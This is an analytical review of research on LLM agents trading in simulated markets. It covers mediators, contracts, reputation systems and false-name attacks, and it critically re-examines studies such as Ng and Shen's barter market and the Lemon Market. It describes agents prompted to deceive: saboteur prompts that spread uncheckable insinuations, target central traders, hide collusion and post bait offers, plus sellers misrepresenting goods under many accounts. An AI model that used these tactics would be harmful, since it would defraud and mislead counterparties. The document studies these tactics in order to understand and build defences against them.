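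The clause doesn't replace missing supplies either. A workshop whose order for parts is cancelled keeps its money but still can't make its own delivery. Failures can therefore keep spreading through production even if nobody has lost anything to fraud.

### What guaranteed exchange leaves open

A mediator can act only once two traders have found each other and agreed on a deal. An attacker can exploit this by proposing attractive trades and never delegating the trade to the mediator. The victim loses no goods, but it may have turned down honest offers in the meantime.

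Safe execution does not make the price fair. If one trader agrees to give two units for one, it ends with 3 − 2 = 1 point and its partner with 6 − 1 = 5, and the mediator carries out this trade as reliably as an equal swap. Better bargaining rules have limits. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026) cites Myerson and Satterthwaite's 1983 proof that no mechanism for trade between two parties with private information can make every worthwhile trade happen without an outside subsidy and without leaving either party worse off than if it had stayed away. For example, a seller who would accept $40 may ask for $50, and a buyer who would pay $45 may offer $38, each trying to get a good price, and they lose a deal that would have helped them both.

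Quality is the most serious gap in the mediator's protection. Suppose a trader can make, at no cost, a shoddy unit that looks fine but is worthless to the recipient. Both traders delegate, and the mediator swaps the units. If only one unit is shoddy, the trader who made it gets 3 and the other gets −1. If both are shoddy, both traders get 0. These payoffs are the same as in the original dilemma, so the traders now face that dilemma over quality instead of delivery.

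*Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* (Huang, Tharas and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar situation with five language models. Each player chose whether to cooperate, which a contract could check, and how much effort to make, which it could not. The models drafted the contracts and a program enforced them. Models told to be selfish cooperated in 82% of prisoner's dilemma games but scored only 40% on the paper's measure of welfare. In the stag hunt, where cooperating is best if the other player also cooperates, the figures were 98% and 32%. When Huang and colleagues removed the hidden effort, the welfare gap between selfish models and models told to help the group shrank from 60 and 68 percentage points to 16, a gap that could be due to chance.

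The gap depends heavily on whether the models are told to be selfish. When effort was hidden and contracts were enforced, models given no instruction about whose welfare to pursue still scored 87% in the prisoner's dilemma and 82% in the stag hunt.

Huang and colleagues also prove a more general limit. They start from situations that a contract cannot tell apart. A contract might say "ship by Friday", for example, without any way to verify whether the goods are damaged. Sound goods should go out on time and damaged ones should be replaced first, but the same rule applies to both. The researchers call such a group of situations incontractible if no single combination of actions is best in all of them. For a mechanism M, they define the cooperation gap as

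Δ(M) = expected value of [highest possible welfare − welfare in the best selfish equilibrium under M].

Their theorem states that this gap is greater than zero for every mechanism in the class they consider, and that some minimum loss applies to all of them.

The theorem makes the strong assumption that, under each of these mechanisms, there are situations with a real chance of occurring in which none of the best outcomes is an equilibrium for selfish agents. The loss follows almost immediately from this assumption, so the real disagreement is about how often it holds. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that it fails if a contract can cover everything that matters, or if unlimited payments can depend on the right outcome. In their May 2026 preprint, they write that "no realistic mechanism" can eliminate the loss, but in the conference abstract of *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* they use the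 more modest "no common mechanism".

Agents may also write poor contracts when a complete one is possible. In the researchers' simulated fishery with a predictable stock, the models could have written an ideal rule, but they often set catch limits far too low. Groups with enforced contracts caught less in total than groups without any. The models renegotiated in only 12% of the rounds in which their contract was provably inefficient.

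Huang and colleagues propose agents that care about total welfare as well as their own gain. Such an agent maximises its own points plus λ times everyone's total, where λ measures how much it cares about the group. In the trade with hidden quality, an agent that makes a shoddy unit gains 1 point and the recipient loses 3, so the total falls by 2. An agent with λ above one half will therefore do good work even though nobody can check it. But an attacker doesn't care about others, and Huang and colleagues warn that a single defector can make a cooperative group collapse. They suggest that agents could inspect each other's source code before working together.

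## Does trade survive when saboteurs join the market?

Trade survived in every market that Ng and Shen tested, including the one that gave traders nothing beyond free communication. They ran their barter market for 200 rounds under eight sets of rules, adding agents that always cheat until these made up almost half of the participants. They then gave the mediated market a harder test, using a language model to write the saboteurs' messages and revising the saboteurs' instructions after each attempt. They conclude that mediation can be "bent but not broken". That describes the results fairly, but the evidence that trade survived because of the mediator is much weaker.

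### Eighteen traders and a growing number of cheats

Each of the three goods, A, B and C, has six producers. All 18 agents run on DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, and are prompted to care only about their own points. An agent can trade and message privately with only 7 to 9 neighbours, including at least three producers of each good it needs. It can also post public announcements under its own name, for example to warn others about a cheat.

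Each round starts with spoilage. The agents then produce, send messages, settle trades and consume what they obtained. They can swap several units in a round. At first, the average agent in the mediated market earned about 7 points a round, the equivalent of three or four successful one-for-one swaps.

Agents can always talk freely. One version of the market offers nothing more, and each of the other seven adds a single mechanism. Four are already familiar: the mediator, binding contracts, complaints and private sanctions. The remaining three rely on monitoring or on records of past behaviour:

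- Global reputation gives every agent a public score that starts at 1. After each trade, the new score is 0.9 times the old one, plus 0.1 if the agent delivered.
- Network rewiring lets agents cut their links to some neighbours and request links to others, with the reputation scores as a guide.
- Governance is a program that watches for agents that defect in over 40% of their trades, repeatedly cheat the same partner, or largely stop producing or trading. It issues a warning, then fines of 2, 4 and 6 points, then a three-round ban.

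The first 50 rounds have no cheats. Four join at round 51, four more at round 101 and another eight at round 151, making 16 of the 34 participants. In this first phase, the cheats are simple programs that produce goods only as bait and never deliver. The table gives the points that the average honest agent earned in each stage. Some totals differ by a point from the sum of the stages because of rounding.

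| Rules | Rounds 1–50 (no cheats) | 51–100 (4 cheats) | 101–150 (8 cheats) | 151–200 (16 cheats) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mediation | 359 | 388 | 402 | 407 | 1,556 |
| Network rewiring | 339 | 342 | 335 | 336 | 1,352 |
| Governance | 318 | 316 | 336 | 319 | 1,288 |
| Communication only | 318 | 310 | 298 | 283 | 1,209 |
| Contracts | 271 | 287 | 285 | 287 | 1,130 |
| Global reputation | 283 | 306 | 259 | 256 | 1,105 |
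| Complaints | 206 | 242 | 214 | 189 | 852 |
| Costly sanctions | 189 | 175 | 161 | 160 | 685 |

### How much did the mediator add?

The mediated market earned 29% more than the market with communication only and 15% more than the market with network rewiring, which came second. It led communication only by 41 points before the first cheat arrived, and by 78, 104 and 124 points in the next three stages. If the lead had stayed at 41 points, the total difference would have been 164 points instead of 347, so a little over half of the mediator's advantage came from the lead growing after cheats arrived. We would expect this pattern if the mediator protected against defection, and it is the best evidence in the study that the mediator helped.

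The mediated market earned more as the cheats multiplied, which is harder to explain. Ng and Shen call this active recovery, but the increase probably came from the honest traders' growing experience, since an agent that never delivers has nothing to offer them. Suppose the honest traders would have earned 450 points in the last stage without any cheats. The 407 they did earn would then be a loss of about 10%, even though earnings rose. Only a 200-round run without cheats could show whether there was such a loss, and Ng and Shen did not include one.

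Language models may also keep cooperating without any protection. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026), Qwen 2.5 models played ten rounds of a game in which each player decides how much money to put into a shared pot. People usually start by contributing about half of their money and then give less, but the models' contributions stayed flat or rose at every model size. The paper is a working draft on a single family of older models, so it is only weak evidence about DeepSeek-V3.

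The mediated market also earned more from fewer trades, 8,330 against 12,563 with communication only. Honest earnings per trade were about 3.4 points with the mediator and 1.7 with communication only. A one-for-one swap earns the two traders 4 points together if both deliver, so the communication-only market must have wasted much of its activity, perhaps on trades where one side cheated or on goods that spoiled. The market with contracts made only 2,717 trades but earned about 7.5 points on each, which suggests that its traders exchanged several units at a time. Ng and Shen write that trade volume goes together with utility, but that doesn't hold across these three markets.

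Agents used the mediator for 57.8% of their trades and dealt directly in the rest. Ng and Shen report a defection rate of 0.0% for the direct trades and suggest that the mediator's availability alone deterred cheating. A rate of zero is odd in a market with up to 16 agents that always defect. Either it covers only trades between honest agents, or no honest agent dealt directly with a defector. Ng and Shen don't report a defection rate for the market with communication only, so it is unclear how much cheating the mediator prevented.

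The wording of the prompt may also help explain the mediator's lead. In the mediated market, agents read in their prompt that delegation was their "strongest tool against defection" and that they should delegate when a partner had a history of defecting. That part of the prompt was empty in the market with communication only. Some of the lead may therefore come from advice about defectors, which any market could give its traders.

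Ng and Shen's mediator also charged no fee. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (2026) points out that comparisons of mechanisms largely leave out the cost of the mechanisms themselves. The mediator's lead of 347 points per agent amounts to 6,246 points for all 18 agents, who used it for about 4,815 trades. By a rough calculation, a fee of 1.3 points per mediated trade would have wiped out that lead, even if agents had kept using the mediator just as often. Split between the two traders, the fee would be 0.65 points each, about a third of what a trader gains from a one-for-one swap.

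Gains were spread much more evenly under governance than under mediation, with Gini coefficients of 0.068 and 0.221. Multiplying each market's total by 1 minus its coefficient, a common adjustment for inequality, makes them almost level, at 1,200 points for governance and 1,212 for mediation. Governance also allows the cleanest comparison in the table, because the governance and communication-only markets both earned 318 points before the attack. In the last stage, the governance market earned 319 points and the communication-only market earned 283. The 36-point difference may be due to governance's program, which suspends cheats at no cost to honest traders.

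### Why did contracts, complaints and sanctions do worse?

Contracts, complaints, sanctions and global reputation all ended below the communication-only condition. The attack can't be the main reason, because all four were already behind before it began.

Ng and Shen blame friction for the contracts' poor results. The two traders had to propose, review, sign and carry out each contract, and either could drop out along the way. Of 4,817 contracts, the other side rejected 723 and let 725 expire. Traders broke 708 of the 3,330 that came due, or 21.3%, despite the 6-point penalty. Ng and Shen think that traders penalized for a breach became less willing to sign again, and that honest traders who would have delivered anyway gained nothing from signing.

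This explanation is plausible, and the later stages support it. Contracts lowered the average agent's earnings by 47 points in the peaceful first stage. Earnings with contracts then rose slightly, while earnings with communication only fell. By the last stage, agents with contracts earned slightly more, at 287 points compared with 283. So contracts may be worth having when almost half of the participants cheat, even if they are a nuisance in a peaceful market.

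Contracts did better than mediation in Tewolde and colleagues' earlier *CoopEval*. In that study, all players in a game voted on one agreement, whereas Ng and Shen's agents had to negotiate separately for each deal. The details of a contract system may therefore matter more than whether agents use contracts or mediation.

The starting score may have contributed to the weak result of global reputation, which Ng and Shen do not explain. A new cheat enters with a perfect 1.0, higher than the score of an honest trader with one recent failed deal. The cheat can then defect six times in a row and still score above 0.5.

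Ng and Shen argue that selfish agents left sanctioning to others. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), which inspired this version of the market, describes this as a second dilemma, because everyone gains when somebody punishes a free-rider, but each would prefer somebody else to pay for it. Ng and Shen also say that few defectors ever faced a complaint, and point to the filing fee and the 2-point fine for an invalid complaint as reasons.

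These explanations don't fit the numbers well. If agents had ignored sanctions and complaints, both markets would have earned about as much as the one with communication only. But the market with sanctions earned 41% less in the first 50 rounds. Too much punishment would explain this better than too little. Each sanction destroys 4 points, 1 from the punisher and 3 from the target, so sanctions would account for the whole gap if the average agent spent about 32 points on them in 50 rounds.

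That is a lot, but the same model also punished often in another experiment. In *Simulating Prosocial Behavior and Social Contagion in LLM Agents under Institutional Interventions*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) showed five models various ways of splitting $30 between two strangers. A model could accept the split and collect $10, or give up some of that money to wipe out the proposer's earnings. DeepSeek-V3 punished most often, largely regardless of the price. However, the prompts in that experiment gave agents personalities and moral traits, while Ng and Shen told their agents to be selfish. A count of the sanctions in the barter market would show which explanation is right.

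### Six versions of the saboteurs' prompt

For the second phase, Ng and Shen kept the mediator and the schedule of arrivals but had DeepSeek-V3 write the saboteurs' messages. Software still controlled the saboteurs' trades and made them defect every time. Ng and Shen told the model in its prompt that only a fall in honest agents' utility counted as success, and each new version drew on the failures of earlier ones.

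| Attack | Main idea | Total utility | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple programs | Always defect | 1,556 | – |
| Version 1 | Basic instruction to sabotage | 1,773 | +14.0% |
| Version 2 | General disinformation | 1,489 | −4.3% |
| Version 3 | Lies tied to real trades | 1,452 | −6.7% |
| Version 4 | Focus on well-connected traders | 1,519 | −2.4% |
| Version 5 | Lies to both sides of a trading pair | 1,519 | −2.4% |
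| Version 6 | Insinuations nobody can check, plus bait offers | 1,350 | −13.3% |

General lies did little harm because honest agents could check them against a public ledger of trades. In Version 6, the saboteur gets around this by first mentioning a real trade between the victim and a partner and admitting that the partner delivered. It then claims that the partner has been giving its best exchange rates to somebody else. The victim can confirm the trade in the ledger but cannot disprove the claim about rates.

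The prompt tells saboteurs to pick the two honest traders with the most partners and turn them against each other. Saboteurs can also hint that a reliable partner is stockpiling and about to stop delivering. The prompt forbids repeated phrases because these revealed in earlier runs that the saboteurs were working together. In the second part of the attack, saboteurs bait traders by offering swaps at slightly better than the market rate that they will not honour.

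In rounds 51 to 100, only four saboteurs were active, but honest agents made 28.5% fewer trades with each other than they did with the simple programs, 1,367 instead of 1,912. Ng and Shen say that the attack reduced the number of honest trades but not their quality, since a mediated swap still earned each side 2 points. Utility over the whole run was 13.3% lower, at 1,350 instead of 1,556, but that includes the first 50 rounds, when there were no saboteurs. If honest agents earned the same 359 points in those rounds of both runs, the loss over the remaining 150 rounds was about 17%.

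Ng and Shen think the bait offers did harm by wasting honest agents' goods and using up some of the limited text that a model can process. They count 766 offers and 1,099 insinuating messages. But 766 offers in 150 rounds is only about five a round for the whole market, or one for each honest agent every three or four rounds. Unless the saboteurs concentrated on a few victims, this was hardly enough to overwhelm anyone, so the insinuations probably did more harm.

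The number of offers also doesn't match the published prompt, which allows each saboteur at most one bait offer a round, and only in its first five rounds. Under that limit, 16 saboteurs could have made at most 80 offers. Either the model didn't follow this limit or the simulation used a different attack from the published one.

### Could the saboteurs vote on the mediator's rules?

The prompt for version 6 presents the mediator's design as one of the saboteurs' two main means of attack. It tells them to propose and vote for "forced settlement", which would remove the protection of the cancel clause. But the agents propose and vote on designs at the start of the session, 50 rounds before the first saboteurs arrive. Ng and Shen describe no second vote, and without one the saboteurs could not have influenced the rules.

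According to the prompt, bait works only under forced settlement, and the cancel clause neutralises it. Ng and Shen do not say which design won, but it was probably one with the cancel clause, because the sample answer in the design prompt contained that clause and the voting prompt described such a design as preventing exploitation. If so, bait could hurt only honest agents who accepted an offer without delegating, and the strongest attack on the mediator was mostly an attack on the trust between its users. The study does not test what happens when saboteurs help to write the rules.

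### The recovery after each arrival

Honest agents' earnings dipped each time a new group of saboteurs arrived. Ng and Shen report that within 10 to 20 rounds, honest agents learned to avoid the newcomers or insist on mediation, and their earnings moved back towards the earlier level while the saboteurs were still in the market.

The spacing of the saboteurs' arrivals helped the market recover. With 50 rounds between arrivals, the honest agents always had at least 30 rounds to trade after they had adjusted. New saboteurs arriving every few rounds might have kept trade from recovering. The saboteurs also couldn't get rid of a bad record. According to their prompt, no honest trader will commit goods to an agent once the ledger shows it to be a defector.

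Ng and Shen's figures don't support their claim that each arrival of cheats does permanent damage to markets with sanctions or complaints. The market with complaints rose from 206 to 242 points after the first four cheats joined, and the market with sanctions lost only one point when the number of cheats doubled from 8 to 16.

### How much of this could be luck?

Ng and Shen ran each of their 14 markets only once, which they list as a limitation. Each run also used a new random network of neighbours, so even two markets with the same rules would differ in who could trade with whom.

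Under the first version of the saboteurs' prompt, honest agents earned 217 points more than with the simple programs, a bigger change than the 206 points they lost under version 6. Ng and Shen attribute this gain to extra trade, which is hard to explain because the software made saboteurs defect every time, so they never delivered any goods. Unless version 1 worked differently, the gain is more likely due to chance, which could just as well have produced the loss under version 6.

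If none of the six prompts made any difference, the seven mediated runs were repeats of one experiment. Their average is 1,523 points, with a standard deviation of about 129. The result for version 6 is 1.3 standard deviations below that average, which is not unusual for the lowest of seven runs. The drop in trade between honest agents is better evidence of real damage, because it is large and is what the insinuations were meant to achieve, but it comes from comparing the same two runs.

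Ng and Shen could estimate the role of chance from data they already have. All seven mediated runs follow the same design for the first 50 rounds, so comparing their totals for that stage would show how much results vary without an attack. The paper gives only one of these totals, the 359 points in the first table.

Studies in this field commonly use few runs because language models are expensive to run, as *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) notes. Some simulations use more. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025), which simulates a labour market, generally uses ten runs per condition. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) used 30 for a simulated online forum, partly because chance events can make identical simulations diverge.

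Runs of the same experiment can differ extremely. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), Llama 4 Scout cooperated 66.6% of the time in one setting of a repeated dilemma, with a standard deviation of 46.9 percentage points. Two runs with almost full cooperation and one with almost none would give figures like these. A researcher who made only one of those runs would have seen either almost full cooperation or almost none.

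### Would the market have survived without the mediator?

On this evidence, trade survived the simple programs, including in the market with communication only. Honest agents' earnings there fell gradually, from 318 points in the first stage to 310, 298 and finally 283, a drop of 11%. By the end, 47% of the participants were cheats. Without a control run, we can't tell what these traders would have earned if there had been no saboteurs.

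The traders described as having "communication only" also met the same neighbours repeatedly, kept records of who had cheated them, and could refuse any offer. Repeated play alone greatly raised the models' earnings in *CoopEval*. Communication can also help. *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (2025) found that groups of language models withstood every tested level of disruption better when they could exchange messages, though groups of people still did better.

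The ability to refuse a partner may be the most important of these protections. *The Subtle Art of Defection* (2026) tested agents that share a common resource. Cooperative groups lasted all 12 rounds without overusing it, but uncooperative behaviour could make the system collapse within one to seven rounds. A greedy agent in a common pool takes from everyone, and the others can't stop dealing with it. A barter trader who recognises a cheat can avoid further losses to it by refusing its offers.

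Ng and Shen tried version 6 only on the mediated market, so nobody knows whether the other markets would have coped with it. The insinuations might do much more harm without a mediator, because a trader who suspects its partner has no safe way to go on trading. But many of the insinuations accuse a partner of giving better rates to others, and a guarantee of delivery does not address that complaint. The mediated market earned 1,350 points under version 6, while the communication-only market earned 1,209 under the simple programs. This comparison favours the mediator, but the two markets faced different attacks and each figure comes from a single run.

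Misleading text can do far more damage when every trader reads it and it casts doubt on information they all depend on. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) simulates a stock market in which agents receive a signal of a share's fair value. In every round, the researchers added commentary to every agent's prompt claiming that the signal was overstated. When the true value jumped and the shares became underpriced, the agents sold instead of buying. In a market of only language models, prices strayed five to seven times as far from the true value as in the baseline. Ng and Shen's saboteurs had a harder task because they had to persuade traders one at a time, and each trader could consult its own records.

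No other group appears to have repeated Ng and Shen's experiment. Ng and Shen warn that the mechanisms may rank differently with other models. They leave combinations of mechanisms to future work, although one of their graphs includes an unexplained curve for a defence labelled "M+GR", presumably mediation with global reputation.

The most similar later test, *BazaarBench* (2026), has no mediator and relies on reputation. In it, 100 agents sell goods to each other and rate their partners. *BazaarBench* put one of five models in charge of 20 agents and in some runs told it to exploit other traders. Under ordinary instructions, 15.4% of these agents' deals as sellers counted as completed even though the item was unavailable or in worse condition than described. Under instructions to exploit, the share rose to 33.4%, and with GPT-5.4 it reached 55.5%. Average weekly earnings per tested agent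 rose from $20 to $33, mostly from selling items they never had.

These figures measure what the cheats gained, not what the other 80 agents lost or whether they kept trading. They do suggest that Ng and Shen's honest agents could identify cheats more easily. In the barter market, a defection goes straight into the victim's records, and the victim can avoid that partner from then on. In *BazaarBench*, many bad deals were recorded as completed, so a trader who relies on those records has no reason to avoid the seller.

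## What happens when one seller poses as many?

Even accurate trading records don't help against a seller that cheats and then changes its name. Ng and Shen's saboteurs kept the same names for the whole run, but on many real platforms a seller needs only a new email address to open an account with no history.

### Why a new name has to cost something

In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) worked out how much cooperation is possible when players can change names at will. In their model, a large group of players meets in random pairs each round and plays a prisoner's dilemma. Both players get 1 point if they cooperate and 0 if they both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 2 points and the other player loses 1. After each round, some players leave and the same number arrive. Everyone can look up what each name has done, but nobody can tell a true newcomer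 from an old player with a new name.

When names are permanent, a mild rule is enough to keep players honest: they cheat anyone who broke the rule in the previous round and cooperate with everyone else. A player that breaks the rule gains 1 point but loses 2 in the next round. If players can change names freely, they still have a reason to build a good reputation, but they can shed a bad one at any time. A player that breaks the rule takes the extra point and returns as a newcomer, and its next partner cooperates.

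In theory, if everyone permanently stops cooperating after a single defection, no selfish player has a reason to cheat, whatever name it uses. But one saboteur or one honest mistake would then end all cooperation. Friedman and Resnick find it hard to imagine that nobody would destroy such a system for fun.

Under the rule that does survive mistakes, veterans cheat newcomers some of the time. Newcomers accept this and count as veterans after one round. A veteran who cheats out of turn has to start again as a newcomer under a new name and can be cheated again.

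Suppose 10% of the players leave each round and veterans cheat newcomers with probability q. A veteran who cheats out of turn gains 1 point and has a 90% chance of still being there in the next round. As a newcomer, it then meets a veteran 90% of the time and loses 2 points if that veteran cheats. The other 10% of the time it meets a fellow newcomer, from whom it could have taken an extra point as a veteran. The expected cost of the new name is therefore

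0.9 × q × (0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 1) = 1.71q,

which outweighs the gain of 1 point if q is above 0.585. Veterans have to cheat newcomers in almost six out of ten meetings just to make a new name unattractive.

The average payoff per round falls from 1 to 1 − α/(2 − α), where α is the share of players who leave each round. The loss is about 5% when α is 10% and 14% when it is 25%, so free names reduce payoffs more in a market with high turnover. Honest newcomers bear most of this loss, and Friedman and Resnick prove that no equilibrium does noticeably better in a large group where mistakes happen.

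### Twelve car sellers, nine of them the same one

The Lemon Market, a used-car market built by Karten and colleagues, charges newcomers no dues and instead starts each new account with a respectable reputation of 0.8. Twelve sellers and twelve buyers trade for 50 time steps. One deceiver controls none, three, six or nine of the sellers and passes off poor cars as better ones. In each step, a buyer sees up to five randomly chosen listings and can bid on one or pass. After a purchase, the buyer rates the seller on how well the description matched the car.

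Gemini 3 Flash wrote the listings for all the sellers, honest and false. Gemini, Claude and GPT took turns as the buyers. Karten and colleagues ran each setting three times, with and without visible reputations, and mainly report the results with visible reputations.

With three false sellers, the deceiver earned less than 5% of all revenue, whichever model did the buying. With nine, it earned 10–17%, and the Claude and GPT buyers accepted more bad deals than the Gemini buyers did. If buyers had chosen at random and all cars had cost the same, the deceiver would have earned about 25% of revenue with three false sellers and about 75% with nine. The buyers therefore avoided most of the bad cars, and the deceiver's share grew roughly in proportion to its number of false sellers.

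The buyers could have avoided more of the false sellers, but they did not use reputation scores systematically. Honest sellers kept almost perfect reputations, while those of the false sellers sank to 0.4–0.5. A buyer who refused every seller below 0.7 would have avoided most of the established false accounts, though not fresh ones at 0.8. A limit of 0.9 would also exclude the fresh ones, but if all sellers start at 0.8, as the list of settings suggests, no seller, honest or false, could make a first sale.

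Bids fell from about ten per step to six as the number of false sellers rose from three to nine, but deception was not the only possible reason. The false sellers replaced honest ones, so buyers had nine honest sellers in the first case and three in the second. If each seller offered one car at a time, a buyer in the second case who saw five of the twelve listings would find no honest one about 16% of the time, and passing would then be the right decision. A market with three honest sellers and no false ones would show how much of the fall came from deception, but Karten and colleagues did not run one.

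### A sceptical prompt and a trained buyer

Karten and colleagues tried to make the buyers more careful with a prompt they call the Skeptical Guardian. It includes a warning that some sellers misrepresent their cars, the normal price range for each level of quality, and an instruction to weigh the description, the seller's reputation and the buyer's own past purchases. In a test on Gemini buyers with six false sellers, the deceiver's share of revenue fell by roughly 30%, while the number of bids stayed about the same. Buyers' surplus, meaning what the cars were worth to them minus what they paid, went from deeply negative to nearly zero.

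That improvement looks too large to have come only from the prompt exposing fraud. If bad cars had caused all the losses, a 30% cut in the deceiver's share should have reduced the losses by about 30%. The price list probably also kept buyers from overpaying honest sellers. Any platform could publish such a list without having to detect false accounts.

A buyer using Qwen 3.5 9B, a small open model, was also trained in markets with eleven untrained buyers. As the buyer improved, the number of false sellers was raised from three to about seven. It was rewarded for spotting false sellers, getting good value and keeping the market healthy. The detection rate rose from 88% to 92%, and the trained buyer's rate of purchases from false sellers was 11%.

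The trained buyer's gain of four percentage points is modest, although it came against more false sellers than the buyer had faced at the start. The buyer already had most of its ability to spot them before training. The other participants were fixed copies of the untrained model, so no seller learned from the listings this buyer rejected. A deceptive seller that adjusts its wording and prices could undo much of the benefit.

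### Did the Lemon Market degrade or fail?

Buyers in the Lemon Market bid less often but kept buying even with nine false sellers, so trade only degraded. Measured by buyers' surplus, however, the market had already failed with six. The average buyer's surplus was deeply negative, so they would have done better to pass in every step, which leaves a buyer with a surplus of zero.

A small share of bad deals can wipe out the gains from many good ones. In the simulation, a car in mint condition is worth $50,000 to a buyer and a poor one $5,000. Suppose every car sells as mint for $45,000. The buyer gains $5,000 from an honest sale and loses $40,000 on a false one, so eight honest sales are needed to offset each false sale. Buyers as a group lose money once the deceiver makes more than one sale in nine, or 11%. Shares of 10–17% fall on both sides of this limit.

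Karten and colleagues describe buyers' surplus as deeply negative only for Gemini buyers facing six false sellers. They don't give the surplus for a market without false sellers, so buyers may have been overpaying before the deceiver arrived. Buyers' surplus also leaves out honest sellers' profits, which are part of the market's welfare, so honest participants as a whole may still have gained from the trade even though the buyers lost.

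The simulated buyers kept bidding because nothing made them leave. They could see the surplus from each of their last ten purchases, but they had no owners who might notice the losses and switch them off. Real customers could turn the gradual decline into a collapse by withdrawing their agents. The false sellers also stay in the market throughout the experiment, so it doesn't test whether trust would return after their removal.

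### How much is a false name worth?

A deceiver's profit from a false account depends on how many bad sales it can make before buyers' ratings ruin the account's reputation, which counts only the last ten votes. Suppose a new account's reputation of 0.8 stands for eight good votes and two bad ones, and every cheated buyer votes against the seller. The account falls below the deceiver's limit of 0.3 when only two good votes remain. If the good votes are the oldest, that takes six bad sales. If the two bad votes are the oldest, they drop out first, and it takes eight. The account lasts longer if some buyers don't vote.

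In the simulation, a poor car sells for $2,500 to $9,000 and a good one for $27,500 to $40,000. At the middle of each range, passing off a poor car as a good one would bring in an extra $28,000. Six to eight such sales would earn the deceiver $168,000–224,000 more than honest descriptions would. Even if it only sold poor cars as fair ones, for $14,000 instead of $9,000, six sales would bring in an extra $30,000. A new name costs nothing, so the seller can start again at once.

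Karten and colleagues don't report how often the deceiver replaced an account, but it may seldom have needed to. With nine false sellers, six bids per step add up to 300 over the 50 steps. If every bid led to a sale at a similar price, the deceiver's 10–17% share would amount to 30–51 sales, or three to six per account, which is fewer than it takes to get an account dropped. The final reputations of 0.4–0.5 were also above the limit for dropping an account. The results therefore mostly measure the harm from having many names at once, and a longer run with more replaced accounts could turn out worse.

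### Winning an auction with two names

Using false names can also be profitable when nobody lies about the goods and everyone delivers. In a Vickrey-Clarke-Groves auction, bidders state what each combination of goods is worth to them, and the auction divides the goods so that the total stated value is as high as possible. Each winner pays the loss its presence causes the other bidders, which is the highest total value they could get without that winner, minus the value they get with it. If each bidder uses only one name, no bidder can do better than to state its true values.

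Suppose two goods are for sale. A rival bids 10 for the pair and has no use for a single good. The attacker values the pair at 6, so if it bids honestly, the rival wins and pays 6. But the attacker can instead bid under two names, offering 10 for one good under each. These bids total 20, so the attacker wins both goods.

Neither name pays anything. Without the first name, the others could get at most 10, from either the rival or the second name. With the first name, they still get 10, because the second name wins its good. The first name therefore pays 10 − 10 = 0, and the same calculation applies to the second.

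| Attacker's bids | Winner | Winner pays | Attacker's gain | True value of the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 for the pair, one name | Rival | 6 | 0 | 10 |
| 10 for each good, two names | Attacker | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 6 for each good, two names | Attacker | 8 | −2 | 6 |

The false bids must be high, as the last row shows. If each name bids only 6, each causes the others a loss of 10 − 6 = 4, and the attacker pays 8 in total for goods it values at 6. With these numbers, the attacker profits only if each name bids more than 7. The attacker also risks a loss if it doesn't know the other bids. If another bidder offers 8 for one of the goods alone, the name that wins this good has to pay 8, and the attacker loses 2.

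Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara (2004), in *The effect of false-name bids in combinatorial auctions*, showed that auctions for combinations of goods are open to false-name bids, in which one participant poses as several. Iwasaki, Katsuragi and Yokoo, in *False-name bidding in first-price combinatorial auctions with incomplete information*, mention that researchers have developed several auctions that resist this manipulation. But according to Lesca, Todo and Yokoo, in *Coexistence of Utilitarian Efficiency and False-name-proofness in Social Choice*, an auction for combinations of goods that resists false names can't always give the goods to those who value them most, if taking part must never leave a bidder worse off.

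A mediator would not help the seller here, because it would deliver the goods and collect the correct payment, which is zero. Buyers' reputations would not help either, since neither name has broken a promise.

### Cutting links to defectors

Agents can also protect each other by refusing to meet known cheats. Network rewiring, which came second in Ng and Shen's barter market, works this way. Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, built a more elaborate version called RepuNet. After each meeting, an agent describes its partner and itself in words and gives each a score from −1 to 1. It can then gossip about the partner to others, and it decides whether to keep the partner as a contact for later rounds. The language model makes all these judgements without a fixed formula.

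Ren and colleagues tested groups of 20 agents, all running on GPT-4o mini. Some were told to care about the group and others to look after themselves. The agents played the prisoner's dilemma, a game about joining an energy-saving programme, and a game in which a trustee can break its agreement with an investor. The table gives the rate of cooperation in the last five rounds, averaged over five runs.

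| Version | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| No gossip | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| No reputations | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Neither | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.17 |

Reputations had a large effect in all three games. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperative agents formed tight clusters and left the defectors isolated. Most of the effect of reputations came from direct experience, since gossip added only two to four percentage points. About 90% of the gossip in the energy game was positive, so the agents rarely used it to warn each other.

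The main experiments do not include agents that return under new names, and this is where the method is most vulnerable. Agents cut links to names, so a cheat can avoid being cut off by changing its name. In RepuNet's prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 3 points each, and a cheat gets 5 from a partner who cooperates. Suppose a cheat changes its name after every meeting and gets no points in rounds when it finds no partner. It then averages 5p points per round, where p is its chance of finding a trusting partner. This is less than a cooperator's 3 points only if strangers find such partners in fewer than 60% of rounds. If a group of agents makes strangers wait, a cheat loses time whenever it changes its name, but honest strangers have to wait as well.

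An attacker could also use false names to exploit the agents' preference for partners that others praise. With ten accounts, the attacker can have nine recommend the tenth, and agents that receive those recommendations would count nine satisfied partners.

### Who pays when names become expensive?

To limit each participant to one name, a market must be able to tell participants apart. Douceur (2002), in *The Sybil Attack*, argues that this is practically impossible in a large open network without a central authority. The market can instead require every account to complete a task that uses up resources, such as a computing puzzle, but an attacker with 100 times the computing power of the weakest honest participant can still pass as 100 participants. The market also has to test all accounts at the same moment, or the attacker can use the same machine to solve the puzzle for one name after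 another, without limit.

Letting existing members vouch for new ones doesn't solve the problem. If three members' recommendations are enough to admit a newcomer, an attacker who gets three names into the market can admit any number of others. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* covers some 90 papers and finds no general solution. Resource tests remained the most common proposal in those papers, despite Douceur's result.

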